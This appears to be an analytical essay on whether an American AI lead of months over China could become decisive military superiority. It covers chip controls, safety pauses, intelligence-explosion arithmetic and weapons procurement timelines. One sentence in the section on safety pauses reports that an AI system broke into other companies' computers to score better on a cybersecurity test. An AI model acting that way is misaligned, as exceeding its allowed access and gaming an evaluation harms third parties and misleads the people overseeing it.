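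The United States acted against this on November 19, 2026, with a rule that requires a licence for advanced AI chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November).

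By Raschka's method, a model that is two months behind at release is roughly eight months behind if its successor arrives six months later, and fourteen months behind if the successor takes a year. The gap between the countries would grow less than this because other Chinese companies would release models in between, although the rule would presumably slow them too. Licences and smuggling could also weaken the rule's effect. Still, of all the measures in force, it seems the most likely to turn a lead of months into a lead of a year.

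The US government could also shorten the lead quickly by allowing large sales of AI chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to spend part of its two-year lead on making superintelligence safe, if necessary, but he also counts on that lead for military dominance. Both may be possible with two years, because six months spent on safety would leave eighteen, which is within the one to three years he thinks could be decisive. But six months would use up all or most of the lead seen in public models.

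Pausing also gives up more progress as research gets faster. At ten times the ordinary pace, a leader that stops for a month while its rival continues loses ten months of ordinary progress. That is when a pause would be most useful for safety, because the systems are changing faster than people can study them. During a pause, the leader could keep building weapons that its existing models had designed, but a rival a few months behind would soon have models just as good and could start designing its own weapons and countermeasures.

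In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year after an AI system broke into other companies' computers to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

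The delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the delay was a real pause, since the company might be using its chips for the later stages of training another model.

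In the same model, a wait before a new AI system may work on its successor has a larger effect. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. They also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

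A delay at one company sets the country back even less. The American lead is measured from whichever American company is in front, so Anthropic can lose ground to OpenAI or Google without the United States losing any to China. The delay's safety benefit is also limited, because the other companies carry on. The part of the six weeks spent on security may even help preserve the lead, by making the weights harder to steal.

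A slowdown long enough to matter for safety would have to include all the American companies, and would therefore shorten the country's lead over China. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including three chip-control bills that he supports. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

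They disagree about how much time safety work requires, but if the United States alone took even the year or two Amodei hoped for, it would have no lead left to turn into military power.

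## How could a lead of months widen into a gap of years?

At the ordinary pace of progress, the American lead over China amounts to only a few months of extra capability, which would not make an army unbeatable. The gap can grow to years only if AI progress becomes much faster.

### When does AI speed up its own progress?

AI research produces better algorithms, which make AI more capable, and more capable AI can do more of the research. This loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement* when AI designs its own successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the first loop from a second, in which existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find new ones.

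A loop like this doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines feedback loops in general in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if each gain in research ability more than offsets this growing difficulty.

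Economists express this condition with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

If r is 2, then by the time total research has doubled, the software has doubled twice and the workforce is four times as large. Doubling total research again takes twice as much work, which the larger workforce finishes in half the time. If r is 1, the workforce doubles along with the work, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is one half, the workforce grows by only about 40 percent while the work doubles, so each doubling takes about 40 percent longer than the last.

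*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review from September, cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data on three subfields of AI research. All are above 1, so progress would accelerate, but at very different rates. In the simplest model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 11 percent less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 28 percent less if r is 1.9. Progress would reach ten times its starting pace once software was a million times as efficient in the slower case, but only about 130 times as efficient in the faster one. According to the review, the estimates come from limited data and simplified models. Presumably, r would also fall as software approached the maximum efficiency that the chips allow.

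These calculations assume that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between gains in efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and gains in capability, which let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. Running more AI researchers helps little with a task that none of them can do. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if every human researcher works on that tenth. The tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner assumes therefore requires AI to take over at least nine-tenths of the work.

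### A six-month lead at ten times the pace

Suppose the follower does everything the leader does, but six months later. The gap at any moment is then the progress the leader made in the previous six months, which is half a year's worth at the ordinary pace. Now suppose the leader progresses at ten times the ordinary pace for one year and then returns to normal. The table shows progress in years at the ordinary pace, starting from the follower's position at month 0.

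| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 15 | 10.75 | 8 | 2.75 |
| 18 | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The lead is six months throughout. The gap reaches five years at month 6, when the follower's own fast year begins, and stays there until month 12, when the leader slows down. The follower then has six fast months left, which bring the gap back to half a year. The gap is above three years for a little over eleven months, which is very little time to build new weapons.

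If the leader never slows down, the gap stays at five years, because from month 6 both countries are moving at the same speed. The gap keeps widening only if progress keeps accelerating. If the leader's pace rose to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times the ordinary one in successive half-years, the gap would be one year after the first half-year, then two, four and eight years after the next three. This is the runaway process that Amodei described as a risk, and an r above 1 would produce it until the software approached its limits.

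Copying reduces the gap by shortening the lead. If the follower could learn of each advance after two months, the gap would peak at 20 months. If it stole the leader's best model at month 6 and had the chips to run it, it would gain five years of progress in a day. At the ordinary pace of research, the same theft would gain it only half a year, so the incentive to steal grows with the speed of research.

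A follower with less compute probably couldn't repeat the leader's path at the same speed. Suppose it advances at five times the ordinary pace during its fast period and takes two years to cover the same ground. The gap then peaks at seven and a half years and stays above three for about 22 months, twice as long as if the follower had matched the leader's speed. The lead also grows from 6 months to 18 and stays there after both countries have slowed down, so the shortage of chips sets the follower back more than its late start does.

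The effect of a lead thus depends on how long it is relative to the takeoff, which is why Bostrom thought takeoff speed so important. If a takeoff proceeded at an even pace over ten years, a follower six months late would never be behind by more than a twentieth of the takeoff's total progress.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

Ten years of progress in one year is a round number that makes the arithmetic easy. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how likely such a speed-up is. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research and counts only improvements in software. The result depends mainly on how much research speeds up at that moment, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits.

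Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI can do all the research, there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. Three years of progress spread evenly over one year would turn a six-month lead into a gap of a year and a half. The five-year gap in the table depends on the less likely ten-year scenario. If progress came in a burst, the gap could briefly be larger.

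Davidson and Houlden illustrate a very large intelligence explosion with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold improvement in software might mean. A company might start with 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. It could end up with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people, each far better than any human researcher. But Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

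An explosion in software could be this fast because it needs no new chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also consider loops in which AI designs better chips and builds more of them. Those loops depend on factories, so they would presumably take longer and give a follower more time to respond. They would also favour the country that could build factories fastest, which might not be the one with the best models.

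### Would a shortage of chips hold it back?

Aschenbrenner considered compute for experiments the most important bottleneck. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers and no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments, or they might think harder about each experiment and need fewer. The size of a software explosion depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

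Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes, and those below 1 are called complements. If a company whose labour and compute matter equally at the start gets 100 times the labour with the same compute, it does about 30 times as much research at an elasticity of 2, ten times as much at 1, and only about twice as much at one half. At one half, adding even more labour would barely help.

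Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour are substitutes, so more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Their second model accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems. A company whose compute grows tenfold can run no more full-scale experiments than before if each one also needs ten times as much compute. In that model, compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of chips could stop an intelligence explosion early.

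The two models use the same data and give opposite answers. The choice between them depends on whether researchers can learn what works in the largest models by experimenting on small ones. If they can, the growing size of the best models matters much less. The data also end before AI was doing much of the research, so they may be a poor guide to a company whose researchers are mostly AIs. The September review of the intelligence explosion calls the evidence on compute mixed.

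Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had typically assumed. So software strongly influences progress, as a software explosion requires, and a follower with few chips could gain a lot by learning the leader's algorithms. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and his figures, which are for training released models, leave out the experiments that produced the algorithms.

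If the supply of chips limits the speed of AI research, progress would speed up less and a six-month lead would remain fairly small. This would weaken the case that a lead of months can be decisive. But the United States has far more chips than China, so its lead would grow steadily over several years even without an intelligence explosion.

### How much AI research does AI do already?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so 46 percent isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, according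 to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

In an earlier report, released in September and also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 workdays for each workday of its human staff. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the staff. People still chose the research priorities, and they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company expected the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thought compute might matter more as other limits eased. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On that schedule, the full feedback loop is still more than a year away, and a country ahead today would have to stay ahead until then.

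Anthropic gives a similar account in *When AI builds itself*. The company says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems, and that this is speeding up its work. It says no system can yet design and build its successor alone. It doesn't consider such a system inevitable, but thinks one could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Figures about tasks don't measure how much faster AI itself is improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from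 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

At twice the ordinary pace, a six-month lead amounts to a year of ordinary progress. Across METR's range, it amounts to about seven to 17 months. The gap does widen, but it remains far smaller than the 20 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison.

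Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. The explanation is plausible, and it shows that the company thinks its research methods are part of its lead.

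Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if overall progress has doubled, researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Part of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI hasn't accelerated, so doubling the total requires software to progress perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times given the uncertainties. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

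By the same arithmetic, software must advance 14.5 to 19 times as fast to reach the tenfold pace in the table, compared with 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Squaring the tenfold figures gives a required speed-up in labour of roughly 200 to 360 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers might provide that much. But the calculation sets the elasticity between labour and compute at 1, and if Whitfill and Wu's less favourable model is right, even an unlimited number of researchers might not be enough.

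Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He notes that the doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI automates AI research.

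Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the same scenario with different data and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He looked at the length of task that AI can finish 80 percent of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on popular benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI's agents and 41 times too long for Google's, and those in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long for both. He also found that the difference was growing. Naam and Mowshowitz could both be right, because agents that finish only short tasks may still speed up research considerably if people can break the work into such tasks. But people would then remain necessary, and the feedback loop would stay incomplete.

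The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this to continue. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. He thinks AI will do any work that people can specify as a task, and people will do the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He was responding to a chart from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the highest level of automation still stood at zero. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa about researchers' speed-up at Anthropic similarly pointed out that if half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and nothing can shorten that half, even instant coding would at most double the output.

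Narayanan's comparison with software companies is a reasonable guide to the next few months, but a weaker one if AI also learns to do the work between the tasks, as the argument for decisive superiority requires. METR's finding is some evidence that the limits are not yet holding Anthropic back, although a doubling is also about the most that Kwa's commenter would expect from faster coding.

### Can one side get far enough ahead?

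Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual progress could give one side a decisive advantage. He pointed to earlier armies that were a few decades ahead of their opponents and often won easily, although no single invention separated them. If technology advanced many times faster than in the past, a few decades of progress would take a few years or less, and a lead that once mattered little could be decisive.

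His argument requires the lead to stay roughly the same length while everything else speeds up, as in the table, and that might not happen. Chinese companies stay a few months behind partly because they keep learning from American models and research, and a follower with its own AI researchers could learn faster too. If copying sped up as much as invention, a six-month lead would shrink to about 18 days at ten times the pace, which is still only half a year of progress at the original pace. The actual gap would probably be between half a year and five years of progress, depending on how much the leader could keep secret.

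Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone can open a large enough gap. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels, and they think supporters of a race imagine that some level will give whoever reaches it power over everyone one level below. If progress is more continuous, no single step would give a country that power, and it might have to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15.

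This is a good objection to the idea that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins automatically. It is weaker against Kokotajlo, because he already assumes gradual progress and claims only that the steps could come quickly. At ten times the ordinary pace, a leader could advance many levels in six months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's points about catching up are stronger. They cite Brundage and Werner's argument that reaching the frontier from behind is easier than advancing it, because more compute and data bring diminishing returns. A follower can also train on the leader's outputs or steal its model. On a widely used five-level scale of security, AI companies generally rank at level 2 or 3, and defending against the most capable states requires level 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a company is very unlikely to reach even level 4 through quick fixes within a few months.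 A rival that saw itself falling behind might also sabotage or attack the leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could produce a large gap, since each system might find the algorithms for an even better one before returns diminished much. Their main reply is that such an explosion would make it more likely that no country could control the result. This reply doesn't apply if we assume that the leader keeps control, as the argument for decisive superiority must. They don't regard theft and copying as conclusive objections to a large gap either, because AI might help companies defend themselves. Companies would need that improved security before research sped up, since a follower gains most from theft when research is fastest.

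## How fast could automated research become weapons in service?

Major American weapons programmes take about eleven years from their official start to a first usable weapon. A six-month lead in AI might put the leader several years ahead in research, but the gap would probably stay that wide for only a year or two unless research stayed fast. To make use of the gap, the leader would have to build new weapons several times faster than the United States does now.

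### From an idea to a working weapon

A new anti-ship missile might begin with research that finds a better way to recognise a ship through radar jamming. Engineers then choose an engine, work out how the parts fit into the body, write the guidance software and calculate how the missile will behave in flight. Nearly all of this is thinking, and AI could in principle do it very quickly.

Building a prototype missile means machining the casing, pouring the explosive and waiting for suppliers to deliver parts, some of which nobody has made before. Each test flight needs a range, a target, suitable weather and a crew. If the missile fails, engineers have to find out why, change the design and build another. AI could shorten the analysis between flights and help engineers learn more from each one, but it can't make the flights themselves happen much sooner. American law also bars a major programme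 from going into full production before it has finished operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions.

A weapon can't be produced until the factories, tools, materials and trained workers are in place. The armed forces then have to train crews, stock spare parts and develop doctrine, the shared rules for how units fight with the weapon. AI can write the manuals and run the simulators, but thousands of sailors still have to learn the system, and their commanders need exercises to find out what it is good for.

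The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, measures how long this takes. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, on which the Pentagon plans to spend over $2.4 trillion. Forty-three of the largest took an average of 132 months to reach "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 were expected to take an average of 149 months, and GAO thinks that average will probably rise, because some programmes have kept their delivery dates while postponing the tests that have to come first.

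These figures leave out the research before the programme and the years of production after the first units. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, for example, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, with eleven more submarines to follow, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). The paper also reports that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

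### If the thinking took no time

Suppose a programme takes ten years, four of which are intellectual work. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, it takes about five months, and the whole programme takes 6.4 years. Even a superintelligence that did the intellectual work instantly would save only about another five months, because the other six years of work would remain.

The 40 percent share is an assumption, and the real share must differ greatly between a submarine and a radio. The table shows how long the same ten-year programme would take with other shares.

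| Share of intellectual work | Years if thinking is ten times as fast | Years if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 6.4 | 6 |
| 60 percent | 4.6 | 4 |
| 80 percent | 2.8 | 2 |
| 95 percent | 1.45 | 0.5 |

The leader could finish a ten-year programme within a six-month lead only if thinking took up at least 95 percent of the programme's time and AI made that thinking instantaneous. AI could also shorten the other stages, for example by finding a design that needs fewer tests. But then the argument depends on how much AI can speed up physical work, and very fast research is not evidence of that.

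In the earlier example of a six-month lead and a single year of very fast research, the gap stays above three years for a little over eleven months. If a shortage of chips slows the follower, the gap stays that wide for about 22 months. If the leader starts developing a weapon when the gap is widest, the weapon arrives about six years later, long after the follower has been through the same fast period.

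The delay alone doesn't close the gap. If the follower's programmes also take six years, its equivalent weapon arrives six months after the leader's, and for those months the leader's newest weapons could be up to five years more advanced. But a country can replace only a small part of its armed forces in six months, since most ships and aircraft serve for decades. The follower would also have had about five and a half years before the leader's weapon entered service to prepare countermeasures, such as decoys or new tactics, using AI as good as the leader had when it designed the weapon. Many of these countermeasures are quicker to produce than the weapon.

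The leader is more likely to gain decisive superiority if research never slows down and the follower stays six months behind. The leader's newest weapons would then stay about five years ahead of the follower's. But that advantage would take six years to appear, and the research lead would have to last that whole time.

Very fast research also makes it harder for the leader to decide when to stop improving a design and start building. If research runs at ten times the ordinary pace, a design frozen at the start of two years of testing and production will be behind by the equivalent of 20 years of ordinary research when the weapon arrives. But if the leader waits six months for a better design, it uses up its lead. Modular weapons that accept new software and parts would help, and most of the programmes GAO surveyed have built or plan to build their systems that way.

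### How much of the delay could a government remove?

Much of the eleven years comes from how the Pentagon buys weapons rather than from physical limits. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) blames a system that rewards officials for awarding large contracts quickly and spending the money before another programme gets it. The Pentagon fixes a weapon's cost, schedule and performance before it knows whether the design works. Leading companies instead review those decisions at least every six months, drop technologies that aren't ready and release a basic product first. The Army took seven years to identify the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle, work that requires no factories or test ranges.

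A government that believed it had only months would presumably skip much of this. The United States already has a faster route, meant to take no more than five years. The F-15EX fighter got through it on time, but it was a new version of an old aircraft and used proven technology. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and many of those struggled to get it ready in time. Weapons that a superintelligence had just invented would also depend on immature technology, almost by definition.

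A leader in a hurry could also choose weapons that are quick to make, such as cheap drones from existing factories, or put new software into missiles and aircraft it already has. Many Ukrainian drones can already fly the last few hundred metres to a target by themselves if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and an army could install a better version of that software on thousands of drones at once. Anthropic's estimate of "weeks, not years" is most believable for this kind of improvement, and Pentagon averages for warships and nuclear missiles are a poor guide to how long it would take.

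Software isn't always quick, though. The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a mostly software system for controlling GPS satellites, and cancelled it in April 2026 because it doubted the system would be ready when needed. AI that writes nearly all of a company's code would surely have helped. But OCX also had problems because its developers didn't take enough account of users' needs, and GAO describes a similar failure in hardware. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that fell short of soldiers' needs and are going into storage.

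Simulation could replace some of the testing. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods. Without AI, they would have expected faster computers to deliver that gain only by 2045. They regard weather as representative of the complex physics behind many modern weapons. They also describe AI methods that found nearly 400,000 stable new compounds, when scientists had been finding about 2,500 a year. When answers are easy to check, as with the design of some explosive charges, AI can try thousands of ideas and need only one to work.

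American programmes could use simulation much more than they do. GAO found that few were testing a fully digital prototype of the whole system in a digital environment. But the weather model learned from decades of measurements, and there are none for a weapon nobody has built. The more novel the weapon, the less an army can trust a simulation of it. Researchers also have to make a new compound and test whether it survives heat, salt water and ten years in a warehouse.

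Governments have moved much faster in wartime. The Mustang fighter went from a British order to a British squadron in under two years, and the Manhattan Project took about three years to produce an atomic bomb. If AI let a country match those speeds for many weapons at once, a lead of two or three years might be enough to put some of them into service. But even these projects took far longer than any current estimate of the lead in released models.

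### What two rocket companies spend their money on

Aerospace firms make many of the weapons a leader in AI would want, including missiles, satellites and interceptors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold, even without better robots. It bases this estimate partly on the published accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

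Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, most of it on engineers' pay and analysis. Another 21 to 22 percent goes on finance, legal work, sales and other office functions. The remaining 31 to 51 percent covers the cost of what they deliver to customers, including welding, assembly, launches and materials, but also the work of manufacturing and quality engineers.

If AI made all the research and office work free, each rocket would still cost 31 to 51 percent of what it costs now, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

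Pimpale thinks automated research could lower the price of many parts, because most of that price pays for suppliers' intellectual work. His example is the star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing. One can cost over $100,000, though its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. He expects even larger savings in defence, where companies pay extra for documentation and for staff with security clearances. An AI system would need clearance only once, however many copies were at work.

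A tenfold cost saving is plausible for specialised parts made in small numbers, but less so for fuel, metal and factory labour. Some of the research budget also pays for propellant, hardware and test facilities, which AI wouldn't make free. A three- to fivefold saving seems easier to defend. Even that would matter greatly in a long competition, because the leader could buy several times as many weapons for the same money.

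When development costs fall, development time falls by less. Even if engineering labour were free, a programme could still wait six months for a test stand. But a programme with more money can build several test stands and try ten prototypes at once instead of one after another. Pimpale doesn't estimate how long the construction projects he describes would take. His forecast for the mid-2030s concerns a large AI lead that lasts for years, and he doesn't claim that a lead of months would be enough.

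### Factories that build more factories

The most ambitious answer to the shortage of time is an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots. Aschenbrenner was vague about how fast this would happen. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to calculate the rate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

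Binder calculates how quickly an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. The automated economy's growth would depend on how long it takes to produce a copy of itself. He estimates roughly a year, or well under two years once he allows for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. He assumes no new technology and uses the production methods of 2017, so he thinks growth would probably be faster.

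The explosion would start slowly, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects economic output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and their output has been doubling every six months. The supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent growth rate, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

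Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A six-month head start would mean only 41 percent more, and a three-month one 19 percent. In the early years, when total output might take four years to double, six months would mean about 9 percent more. An advantage of that size helps in a long war of production but doesn't make anyone unbeatable.

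Output would have to double about every eight weeks for a six-month lead to give a country ten times its follower's production. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses a case for doubling every week. It divides the industrial explosion into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without human help, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Growth that fast would presumably come late in this process, and a country six months ahead at the start would have to stay ahead until then.

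Binder regards slow adoption as a small problem. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years' delay after that is "a rounding error". That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will ever happen, but not if it is who wins a race by a few months. A country would lose a lead that short if it took two years longer than its rival to allow robots into its factories.

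He makes a better point about tasks that only people can do. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because those whose tasks are automated can move to the ones that aren't. So even if a single weapons programme can only go so fast, many more can run at once. A leader with millions of artificial engineers could start hundreds of projects together, and after five or six years might put a whole generation of new weapons into service. This makes a lead of several years more dangerous but makes little difference to a lead of months.

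### Limits on intelligence

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei listed five kinds of limit that would stop even a country full of geniuses from doing everything at once. Experiments can run only as fast as the outside world allows, and some can't begin until others have finished. Researchers may lack the data they need. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that more intelligence hardly improves predictions of them. Laws and human habits restrict what can be done. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

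Amodei was writing mainly about medicine, but a weapons designer faces the same limits. Greater intelligence doesn't make a rocket motor burn faster in a test. The enemy holds the most useful data about its own radar. A battle between thousands of drones may depend on small accidents that neither side can foresee. In his later military essays, Amodei is much more optimistic about how quickly AI could turn designs into arms, but he hasn't explained why these limits would be weaker for weapons.

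Amodei also thought AI would gradually get around many of the limits, for example by inventing experiments that give quicker answers. He predicted that it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, the same tenfold pace that Aschenbrenner expects in military technology. But the limits are strongest at the start, and a lead of months may end before anyone has built the new instruments or changed the rules.

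Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much more delay. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change, and is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around the new motors.

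Military work is very dangerous, so their argument would seem to apply strongly. But armed forces can order people to change and can accept risks that no hospital would, and a government that fears defeat has more reason to hurry than a factory owner did in 1900. Binder also thinks AGI would spread more like a supply of skilled workers, who fit into existing jobs, than like cars or trains. That is convincing for designing parts or filling in forms, but less so for command in battle, where officers have to decide how far to trust a machine that has never been used in a war.

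### Getting armed forces to use it

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed the best-known theory of why some militaries adopt new ways of fighting and others don't. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much a military must reorganise to use it. Rich countries can usually adopt an innovation that is expensive but suits their existing forces. When an innovation requires new kinds of units, careers and training, an old and successful military may find it harder to adopt than a newcomer does.

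Cheap autonomous drones require a lot of reorganisation. An air force whose senior officers are pilots has to give money and status to people who manage software. Horowitz's theory implies that the country that invents such weapons won't necessarily be the first to use them well. But the theory doesn't automatically favour China. China's armed forces have fought no major war since 1979, and the Communist Party keeps close control over their commanders, who might find it hard to delegate decisions to machines or junior officers.

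Richard Danzig makes the same point about the Pentagon by comparing it to someone at a feast with a jaw wired shut. Another of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral" belief in it. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to switch its computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with few chips could be ready sooner than one with many if it had already connected its chips to its armed forces and intelligence agencies.

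American forces don't automatically have access to the best American models. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that American forces could hardly use the most powerful models for many of the most important defence tasks, because they lacked the computing infrastructure and bought technology too slowly. They thought China had already integrated its AI companies closely with its military. Politics can also limit access. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's software from its systems, then reversed the order in the summer of 2026. While such an order is in force, American forces gain little from any lead Anthropic has.

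Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* treats AGI as an information technology, like electricity or the first digital computers, that has no military effect until someone integrates it with other things, such as hardware. The value of a better model therefore depends on the weapons, sensors and networks it can control, and a country with a slightly worse model may have more of them.

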